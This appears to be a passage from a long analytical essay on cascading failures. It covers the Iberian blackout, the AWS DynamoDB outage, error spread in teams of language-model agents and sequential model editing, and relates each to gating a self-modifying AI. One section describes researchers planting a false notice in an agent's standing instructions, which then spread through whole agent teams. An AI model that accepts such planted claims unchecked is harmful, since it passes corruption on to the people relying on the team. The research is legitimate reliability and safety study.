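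Twice in the half-hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. One set of swings repeated every 1.6 seconds and came from an instability in southern Spain. The other repeated about every five seconds and involved the whole continental grid. Spanish and French operators calmed both by cutting exports, switching on extra lines and fixing the flow on a direct-current link between the two countries. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors when the swings briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

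### The cascade of 28 April

The times below come from ENTSO-E's briefing and Power Magazine, except the last, which comes from the trade site Digital Substation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW and so absorb less reactive power. Small wind and solar units lose another 208 MW. Net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switch off. |
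| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Emergency systems begin cutting off customers. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. The link to Morocco has already gone. |
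| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France. |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete. |

Every plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage for the others and brought more of them to their limits. The two effects had the same sign, the arrangement Allesina and Tang found most destabilising. By 12:33:18 about 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of generation had disconnected, roughly a tenth of the 25.6 GW of demand that Spain was about to lose.

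The emergency systems then responded to the wrong problem. Their designers had mainly expected a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, so the systems cut off customers until supply and demand match. The frequency was falling, but cutting off customers also tends to raise the voltage, because their equipment absorbs reactive power and lines carry less current without them. The panel found that the systems worked as designed and could not stop the collapse. Meanwhile, the direct-current link, which operators had set to a fixed flow to calm the earlier swings, kept exporting power until five seconds before the end.

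Some plants disconnected earlier than they should have. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, reports that the Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its grid side was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) places the overvoltage at collector substations, where the output of several plants is combined before entering the main grid and where transmission operators could not observe it. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some plants had set their protection below the required threshold. Others disconnected with no delay to let a brief spike pass.

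A cautious setting makes sense for the owner of a single plant. An unnecessary disconnection costs the owner perhaps an hour's sales, while high voltage can ruin expensive equipment that the owner has to pay for. The owner bears only a tiny part of the cost of a blackout. So unless somebody sets the thresholds with the whole grid in mind, local protection can harm the grid even when every device works and every owner is sensible.

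The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain synchronized with the European grid. Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, uses these results in *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) to blame others. It counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and maintains that it did not itself fail. The company has an obvious interest in this reading, and its own manual switching of the reactors was too slow, although the rules allowed it.

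How far complexity is to blame is also debatable. The panel says that several interacting factors caused the blackout and no single one would have been enough, which is how Perrow describes a system accident. But people knew about some of these factors beforehand. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that Spain had persistent trouble with high voltage, which had often led protection devices to disconnect plants and customers. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that the grid operator had identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. The blackout fits poorly with Perrow's strict definition, in which everyone is trying very hard to be safe, because there were known gaps and broken requirements on such a large scale.

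### How two copies of a program emptied a record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its customers and its own services find each other through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. If the record for that name is empty, nobody can make a new connection to the service, even if all its machines are working.

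The missing record was for the Northern Virginia region of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change constantly as machines fail or are added, so software maintains them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes the two programs that do this. The Planner monitors the machines and regularly produces a new plan listing the addresses each name should have. The Enactor changes the records to match the plan. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centres, and each can do the whole job if the others fail.

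The failure involved two of these copies, here called A and B:

1. Enactor A confirms that its plan is newer than the one in force and begins to update the records one by one. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner produces many newer plans in the meantime. Enactor B takes one of the newest and quickly applies it to every record.
3. Enactor B starts a clean-up routine, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
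4. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main record and overwrites the new plan with its old one. It checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stops it.
5. The clean-up routine deletes Enactor A's plan because it is so old. But that plan is now in force, so all the addresses in the record disappear.
6. With the active plan gone, the system is in an inconsistent state, and none of the three Enactors can apply a new plan.

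Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process gets to a shared record first. This one occurred at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Amazon's engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 a.m. They repaired the system by hand and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m.

Each step is reasonable by itself, and no machine had to break, so this outage fits Perrow's idea of a system accident better than the Spanish blackout does. It also shows that any gate can rely on an outdated check. Enactor A's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time Enactor A acted on it. A self-modifying AI would have the same problem if it tested a change against its current version and then installed it after other changes had been made. The remedy in both cases is to repeat the check at the moment of writing the change, which takes time but doesn't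 require the system to understand itself any better.

### Why the outage outlasted its cause

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 a.m., but other services stayed down for most of the day. The worst delays were in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. EC2 can't start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. Virtual servers already running were unaffected.

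When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases of a very large number of machines at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the manager had renewed every lease.

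That recovery overloaded the next system. New virtual servers need network settings before they can communicate, and the program that distributes these settings had a large backlog until 10:36 a.m. Another program, which checks the health of AWS's load balancers, was bringing new servers into use before their settings had arrived. It repeatedly removed servers that failed its checks, then restored them once they passed. This switching overloaded the program, and its late results triggered another safety measure that took working capacity out of service. Engineers turned that measure off at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped.

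*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "metastable" for failures that persist after their cause has gone. They usually persist because an overloaded system creates more work for itself. In slides for a later study, Huang (2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A brief disturbance cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, and users' programs resend them, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the disturbance ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep failing and programs keep resending them.

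The service can recover only if someone reduces new requests to below 500 a second, where even a doubled load fits within the capacity of 1,000 and the queue clears. A service that always receives fewer than 500 requests a second therefore recovers from any brief disturbance of this kind, while one that receives between 500 and 1,000 works normally until something disturbs it. An operator receiving 700 requests a second would see 30% of capacity to spare and might well feel safe. Operators accept this risk because avoiding it in this example would mean leaving half their machines idle.

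In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for such failures and found 21, at companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Repeated requests sustained more than half of them, and engineers ended more than half by cutting the load directly. About 45% of the triggers involved hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes. The sample has limits because companies choose what to publish and the researchers often had to judge from thin descriptions whether a failure was metastable.

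On these figures, metastable failures make up only about 3% of reported incidents but at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes one of the four, which also began in DynamoDB, on 20 September 2015. The lease manager's collapse in 2025 has all the signs of another metastable failure. Each failed attempt at a lease caused at least one more, so the spread ratio was at least one. AWS has some of the world's most experienced operators and had met this pattern several times, but it still had no procedure for this instance, so fixing one metastable failure evidently doesn't reveal where the next will occur.

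This limits what rollback can do for a self-modifying system. Restoring the old version removes the trigger, as repairing the DNS record did. But if the bad change has left a backlog, expired leases or corrupted data, the old version has to restart in conditions it may never have run in before.

### Why copies of one program are not independent

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several backups together. Amazon's three Enactors ran in different places, so they were well protected against a fire or a power cut. But they ran the same program and changed the same records, so a flaw in either could stop all three.

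Suppose each of the three copies is independently down for one hour in 1,000, and a shared flaw also stops all three for one hour in 100,000. The flaw then causes nearly all total failures, so adding a fourth copy would make almost no difference. A different kind of safeguard might help, such as a simple program that refuses to publish an empty record, because it would be unlikely to have the same bug.

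Running three copies of the Enactor also created the problem, because any of the three could overwrite another's work. This supports Perrow's warning that safety devices add new ways to fail. A single copy wouldn't necessarily have been better, since address updates would have stopped whenever its data centre did.

Hidden dependencies can link systems that seem separate. AWS divides its cloud into regions so that a failure in one does not spread to the others, and this mostly worked. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. But for about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because Redshift was looking up user groups through a service in Northern Virginia.

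AWS's customer support site had a backup in another region and switched to it as planned. It also had a way to bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond. That night the system responded, but with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate users. Designers usually plan for a part that stops working, but the same safeguards can miss a part that produces wrong output. An AI's gate has the same problem, because a damaged gate that still returns verdicts is much more dangerous than one that has crashed.

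The Spanish plants also had a common cause of failure. They had different owners, but the same rising voltage reached all of them, and most of the wind and solar plants followed the same fixed-proportion rule. A single rooftop panel has little effect on the grid, but thousands with similar settings switch off at about the same voltage, like one large power station that no operator can see or control.

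### Whether the controls do more good than harm

Disasters give an unfair picture of automatic controls, because almost nobody writes a report when a control works. AWS promises a public summary only for problems with a broad and significant effect on customers, so it will not publish one when software detects a failed server and moves its work elsewhere within seconds. Evidence on the net effect of these controls is therefore mostly indirect.

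Some of it comes from the blackout itself. The lines to France disconnected automatically when Spain fell out of step with the rest of Europe's grid, which carried on undisturbed apart from a small area near the border. The solar plants in Badajoz also disconnected automatically, but this caused harm because they had been holding down the voltage for their neighbours. The Iberian grid, by contrast, was a threat to its neighbours by 12:33:21, so cutting it off contained the failure.

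Grids have a good record. The engineer Keith Bell, quoted by UKERC, estimates that one or two major power outages happen somewhere in the world each year, and he concludes that operators mostly succeed. People, rules and machines together produce this record, so automatic protection accounts for only part of it. The frequent disconnections that EPRI describes are closer to direct evidence of how well automatic protection works. Before 28 April they did not end in a national blackout, and many presumably saved equipment from damage, but a system close to its danger point also produces runs of harmless failures.

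AWS engineers turned off the load balancers' safety measure at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors, so at that moment the measure was doing more harm than good. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., soon after EC2 had recovered. They evidently believe that it helps in normal conditions, but this is the judgement of the people who built it, not a measurement.

A rough calculation suggests that they could easily be right. If automation causes one outage of 14.5 hours every ten years, that averages about 14 seconds a day, so the automation reduces total downtime if it prevents more than that. This is easy to achieve for a service on the scale of AWS. But the calculation treats all downtime as equal, and an outage that hits thousands of companies at once is worse than the same number of hours scattered among them. The automation may still do more harm than good if the system can't recover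 from its rare failures.

The blackout in Spain is as much evidence for automating the right controls as it is against automation. Operators could hardly have managed the failure themselves, because only 22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of step with Europe. The shunt reactors, which depended on people, were too slow to help.

### What the operators changed

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, new tests for the lease manager's recovery, and a way to slow incoming work as queues grow. The limit on removals is probably the most widely useful of these. The load balancer can still remove a few bad servers, which is the common case, but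 it can't act fully on an implausible result, such as half the servers failing together.

The European panel recommended more automation for Spain: automatic switching of shunt reactors, renewable plants that respond to voltage, and emergency systems that can recognise a rapid rise in voltage. It also wants Spain to keep to the 420 kV limit and grid operators to check plants' protection settings. The recommendations are not binding. In autumn 2025, after the blackout, Red Eléctrica told the Spanish regulator about new sudden swings in voltage, according to a news story carried by Briefly's *Is another major blackout on its way to Spain?*. Red Eléctrica reported that by April 2026 plants with a combined capacity of 12.5 GW had joined a new voltage-control service, including 4.5 GW from renewables, waste and combined heat and power plants.

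The panel also asked grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. Spain had many of these before April 2025, and routine checks might have found the faulty settings while each could still disconnect only one plant.

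## Errors in teams of language-model agents

Several AI agents can divide up a task and send each other their results as text. Developers build such teams so that agents can work in parallel and check one another. But an agent that relies on another's message also takes in any mistake in it, so the same link can carry an error or a correction, as can the links between a power grid and its control centre. Agent teams are easier to study than grids because researchers can run the same team hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

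### Five ways to organise a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. The five arrangements were:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
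- In a coordinated team, a central agent hands out work to three others, checks what they send back and combines it.
- In a debating team, three agents challenge one another's answers for three rounds and then settle on one.
- A hybrid team has a central agent, but the others can also message each other directly.

All five had the same tools, the same instructions and the same average budget of about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, so no team could do better just by reasoning more. The table shows the results for two of the teams.

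| Task | Single agent succeeds | Independent team | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +81% means a rise from 35% to 63%. Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%.

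The two extremes, +80.8% and −70.0%, come from a financial task and a Minecraft task respectively. The financial task is what Simon calls nearly decomposable. One agent reads company filings, another reads the news, a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. The Minecraft task is not nearly decomposable, because an agent had to craft an item and each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. In a coordinated team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third did any crafting.

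The software and command-line results each come from only 20 tasks, so any one model's figure on those tasks could be off by about 20 percentage points.

### What "17 times" measures

Kim and colleagues also estimate how much each arrangement amplifies errors, and here the differences look dramatic.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
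|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debating | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinated | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The amplification figures come from each run's trace, the log of everything the agents wrote. They are meant to capture the extra work that coordination failures cause, though Kim and colleagues give no formula. They are not failure rates. A single agent already fails about 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often. The last column shows the actual ratio, worked out from the success rates. (Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than their own averages imply.)

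The trace measure is also hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages and, by the same researchers' count, have no coordination failures, yet they get the highest score. In a statistical model that includes each team's other features, amplification has no detectable effect on success.

Agents left out information they needed at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in debating teams and 8.3% in coordinated ones. Contradictions were also most common in independent teams and least common in coordinated ones. So agents do catch some mistakes when they read each other's work. But the debating and coordinated teams solve few, if any, more tasks than a single agent, so they must also make about as many new mistakes as they catch or run short of budget.

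Teams also fail in ways that a single agent can't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 failure modes in three groups: faulty specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Of these groups, only misalignment requires more than one agent. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, coordination failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at rates of 1.8% in coordinated teams, 3.2% in debating teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated rules for who talks to whom. This supports the part of the failure claim about more ways to fail.

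### The cost of adding agents

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fit the formula

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

where *n* is the number of agents and *T* the number of turns. Five agents need about 51 turns and ten need about 157, so doubling the agents roughly triples the turns. Pairs of agents multiply faster still, from 10 to 45. With a fixed budget, each turn then gets less reasoning. A single agent has about 670 tokens for each of its 7.2 turns, while a hybrid team has about 110 for each of its 44.3.

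The formula is less reliable than its exponent suggests. It comes from averages for one to four agents, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. Teams of three agents took from 11.4 to 26.1 turns, depending on how they were organised. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven in debating teams, and gained little beyond five in coordinated teams.

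Kim and colleagues' full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success on combinations it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version, which uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. The measurements of messages, overlap and error amplification therefore add about one percentage point together.

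The researchers regard as their most robust finding that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold matched 94% of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks and may be a good rule of thumb. But the term that tests it directly is no longer statistically significant once they account for similarities between results from the same benchmark (*p* rises from 0.004 to 0.105). The baseline term remains significant, but it shows only that teams do well on tasks where a single agent also does well.

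Newer models have also replaced all of those in the main comparison. Kim and colleagues tested three later models on the web task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, independent teams did worse than a single agent (35% against 45%), but with two Gemini 3 models they did slightly better. The statistical model wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best with each of the three.

### How agents take up an error

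Success rates don't show how a mistake travels. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a team. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, but not if the agent mentions the claim only to reject it. The chance *s* that agent *i* has adopted the claim changes in each round as follows:

new *s*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

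The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, where δ is the chance of dropping it in a given round. The second covers an agent that didn't hold the claim and took it up, where β is the chance that a message from one convinced agent convinces it, and ∏ multiplies over all the agents whose messages agent *i* reads.

Under this formula, an agent becomes much more likely to be persuaded as more of its colleagues are convinced. Xie and colleagues estimate β at 0.37 in teams where every agent can read every other agent's messages. At that value, one convinced colleague persuades an agent 37% of the time, three do so 75% of the time, and five 90%. The formula assumes that agents treat every message as separate evidence, even when five colleagues have all copied the same source. A careful reader would give those copies little extra weight.

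While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if βρ > δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. The ratio βρ/δ works much like the spread ratio for power lines. The value of ρ is 3 for four agents who all read each other, and about 1.7 for one supervisor who exchanges messages with three workers. It is zero for a one-way chain because the chain has no loop, as Gardner pointed out for networks in general. A claim can still pass down a chain, and in the chain-like teams 92% of the agents ended up holding it.

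Xie and colleagues estimate δ at between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had accepted it. For four agents who all read each other, βρ is 1.11, at least 44 times δ. Such a team needs agents that are harder to convince and more likely to correct themselves, because removing a few links would make no practical difference.

Xie and colleagues tested six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even though some of the teams included a reviewer. Models are trained to trust their standing instructions, so the result indicates what happens when a trusted source is wrong, but gives little idea of how often an ordinary mistake would spread.

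How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In two frameworks with a central supervisor, an error planted with the supervisor reached all the agents, while one planted with a worker reached only 16% of them in one framework and 10% in the other. The supervisor filters what the workers send, but its own messages go unfiltered. The coordinated team has this weakness even though it had the lowest error amplification in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

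Xie and colleagues also built a check that leaves the connections as they are. It intercepts each message, splits it into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from the record pass, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The check can look for outside evidence on the rest or pass them on marked as unverified. It kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Perrow's warning about safety devices applies here too, because if a false claim got into the confirmed record, the check would block any later message correcting it.

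### Predicting a team's errors from its members

If every change to a team required testing the whole team again, checking large teams would take a great deal of work. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used measurements of a team's members to try to predict how the team would respond to an error.

Yu and colleagues run the same question through the team twice, once with an added error, such as a false fact or irrelevant material. A separate model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output have changed. They repeat this for many pairs of runs, covering four kinds of error, to estimate how strongly each agent's input responds to earlier messages and how strongly its output responds to its input. They then multiply these responses along each path through the team and add the results. Suppose agent A passes on 60%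 of a change to both B and C, B passes on 50% of what it receives, and C passes on 20%. If the final answer simply adds their contributions, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 42% of the change reaches it.

Yu and colleagues tested this on three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six kinds of team. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the cases in exactly the right order and 0 if there is no relation. Their method averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit from the original error to the final output. It was only slightly better than the direct fit at predicting the size of the response, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. The method is therefore good at ranking set-ups by their sensitivity to errors, but much less good at predicting how sensitive each one is.

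The scores measure how much an output changes when someone adds an error, not how likely the team is to fail. They also depend on the scoring model's judgement. Yu and colleagues checked how well such models agree with stronger ones, but they used a different scoring procedure and accept that this check does not validate the measurements behind their predictions.

A variant of the method can also find a faulty agent. When Yu and colleagues disabled part of one agent, the variant correctly identified that agent 77% of the time. Choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most worked only 43% of the time, presumably because a fault in one agent also changes the behaviour of agents downstream. In another test, restoring the original instructions of just the one agent that the method selected raised the team's accuracy from about 17% to about 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%.

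Yu and colleagues needed about 100 measurements per agent for stable estimates, so the work grows with the number of agents, not the number of possible combinations. This is some evidence against the checking premise. But their estimates apply to one fixed way of connecting the agents, and new connections would need new measurements. The method also adds effects together, so it can't represent two errors that are harmless separately but harmful in combination, which is the kind of interaction Perrow thought most dangerous.

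### When later agents correct a mistake

Not every error spreads. Yu and colleagues found that an error shown to only one agent lowered the team's accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error in material that all the agents received lowered it by 16 to 27 points. When all the agents have read the same false statement, none of them is in a good position to notice it. This is a common-cause failure, like the flaw that stopped all three copies of Amazon's Enactor.

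The damage from a shared error also depended on how the team was organised. With one of the Qwen models, the error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a team of densely connected agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that reviewed its own work.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents corrected errors much more often than they amplified them. In chains of two or three agents, each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. Between one agent and the next, 54.6% of tracked claims were corrected or weakened and 7.3% got worse. In three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

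This fall may have little to do with correction, however. The models seem to have run in the same order every time, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, since Llama's average score matches the third agent's to six decimal places. So the score may have fallen just because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. Running the chains in a different order would have settled the question. A slightly cleaner comparison, between a single agent's answer (0.418) and an answer that one model had revised itself (0.371), suggests a real but smaller improvement.

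About 15% of the changes made during correction deleted a claim or spoiled a correct one, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents. An agent can reduce false statements by writing more vaguely, but this may not help a later agent that needs the detail.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Xie and colleagues. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question, so each could work out its own answer and compare. Xie and colleagues planted a notice about the team's own data, which an agent could not refute from general knowledge. Whether agents correct an error or pass it on seems to depend on whether they have some independent way of recognising it.

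### Connections that nobody planned

All these experiments rely on the researchers knowing which agents can communicate, but a developer may not know this. For example, a company might run 1,000 agents that it intends to work separately, but that can all read and write files in the same folder.

This team is nominally independent, with no links between its members, but any agent that looks in the folder can read notes left there by others. One mistaken note could then act like an error in shared material, which did far more damage in Yu and colleagues' experiments than an error shown to a single agent.

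If 600 of the agents later made the same mistake, that alone wouldn't show that it had spread from agent to agent. The agents run on the same model and have similar tasks, so many may have made it independently. To estimate a spread ratio, an investigator would need to know how many made it only because of something they read in the folder.

Testing each agent in isolation would miss the folder's effect. A check on a team of agents therefore has to cover the connections that actually exist as well as those in the design.

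### Number, connections or checks

The number of agents does not explain failure well. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, teams of three independent agents solved 37% of the tasks, while teams of three debating agents with the same budget solved 48%. Larger teams use more of their budget on messages, and whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the task can be divided.

Connections matter more, but their effect depends on what agents share through them. The debating team did better than the independent one because its agents could read and challenge each other's work. The hybrid team had more connections than the coordinated one and did no better. Kim and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of connections from that of checks, since agents in all their connected teams also check each other.

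Xie and colleagues' message check comes closer to separating the three factors, because it changes nothing else about the team. The planted claim reached every agent in five of the six frameworks without the check, while at least 89% of runs with the check ended without the claim in the final result. The two figures come from different experiments, but the gap is so large that checking is probably the most important factor.

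Adding a reviewer is not enough, though, since some of the teams that failed completely had one. The message check had its own record of confirmed claims and could look for outside evidence, while a reviewer that reads only what the other agents have written is likely to share their mistake. A self-modifying AI could have a thousand copies of itself decide whether to accept a change and gain very little if they all relied on the same faulty description of that change.

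## Editing a trained neural network

The layers of a neural network depend on one another much more closely than the agents in a team do, and they exchange only long lists of numbers rather than text that people can read and check. If strong integration makes a system unsafe to modify, the harm should be easy to find in a neural network. Researchers can look for it by changing a single weight, fact or skill and then testing what else has changed.

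### The cost of complexity

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher devised a simple evolutionary model of why changes to complex things usually hurt. In the version in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, an organism with *n* independent traits is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the best-adapted organism is another point at a distance *d*. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to that point.

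If the mutation makes an angle θ with the straight line to the optimum, the new squared distance is *d*² + *r*² − 2*dr* cos θ. This is smaller than *d*² only if cos θ is greater than *r*/2*d*. With many traits, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to that line, and cos θ is typically only about 1/√*n* away from zero. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

1 − Φ(*r*√*n*/2*d*)

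where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. If *r* is a fifth of *d*, the chance is 31% with 25 traits, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400. The geneticist Allen Orr showed that complex organisms should adapt more slowly as a result, an effect that biologists call the "cost of complexity".

A self-modifying system could make more attempts, but its gate would then have to reject more harmful changes. If the gate accepts every helpful change and 5% of the harmful ones, about 10% of accepted changes are harmful with 25 traits, and 68% with 400.

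This is only an analogy, and even in biology the disadvantage of complexity has limits. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* uses a version of the model in which a mutation affects only some of the traits. Assuming that the 100-trait organism is equally far from the optimum in every trait, a mutation that disturbs only 25 traits, each by as much as before, is half as large overall and helps 31% of the time instead of 16%. Orr found that complex organisms take smaller steps towards a fixed optimum, but *FISHER'S GEOMETRIC MODEL WITH A MOVING OPTIMUM* finds that they take larger steps towards a moving one.

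The main difference is that edits to a neural network are aimed rather than random. Training calculates which direction reduces the network's errors, and a step straight towards the optimum helps however many dimensions there are, as long as it is less than twice the distance to the optimum. But an editor can aim only at what it measures, so the effect of a well-aimed edit on the model's other abilities may be not much better than that of a random one.

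### How to change one fact

Developers would like to correct a model's facts without training it again. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the usual approach. Part of each layer works rather like a lookup table. One matrix turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a key, and a second matrix turns the key into another list, the value, which influences the next word. To make a model name a new American president, an editing program does the following:

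1. It gives the model the words "The president of the United States is" and records the key at "States", the last word of the subject.
2. It searches for a value that would make the model continue with the new name.
3. It changes the second matrix so that the recorded key produces the new value, while a large sample of other keys produce nearly the same values as before.

The third step has an exact solution. If *W* is the matrix, *k* and *v* are the new key and value, and *K*₀ and *V*₀ are the sampled old ones, the program finds the change Δ that minimises

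λ₁‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *v*‖² + λ₂‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖²

The first term measures how far the model is from the new fact, and the second measures how much the old facts in the model have changed. The two λs weight the terms.

An edit meant for one key also changes the output for any key that overlaps with it. Suppose the matrix is a single row, (1, 2), so the key (1, 0) produces 1 and the key (0, 1) produces 2. Changing the row to (5, 2) makes the first key produce 5 and leaves the second alone. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both, used to produce 2.2 and now produces 4.6. If each key is 10,000 numbers long, at most 10,000 keys can have no overlap with one another, and a large model has to recognise far more subjects than that. Some leakage is therefore unavoidable, and the practical question is how quickly it builds up.

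### The first long sequences of edits

In early tests, the damage from editing built up fast. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made one edit after another to two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. The edits inserted false statements, so the models could not have already learned them.

With ROME, a method that edits a single layer, almost every new edit worked at first. But the edits increasingly changed related facts too, and the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit made the model lose nearly all the edited facts and the ability to do the tasks, and new edits soon stopped working. With MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers,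 the model lasted for about 1,400 edits and forgot only about a third as many facts.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the model's breakdown to integration. The layers learned to work together during training, so if one keeps changing while the others stay the same, the others eventually can't use its output. This explanation fits the MEMIT results, since the edit that finally broke the model did no such damage when the researchers applied it before any others.

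It doesn't fit ROME nearly as well. Some ROME edits ruined the model even when they came first. These edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, so a check that measured only the size of each change would have stopped them. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reported that a revised version of the method preserved the model's performance on other tasks over long sequences of edits, though each edit was slightly less likely to work. So at least part of the collapse came from the editing tool, not the network.

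### From a thousand edits to ten thousand

Later methods try to protect what the model already knows. AlphaEdit, published in 2025, allows only changes that have no effect on the sampled old keys. Liu and colleagues, who have a rival method, tested AlphaEdit and MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model. Both failed after about 2,000 single edits.

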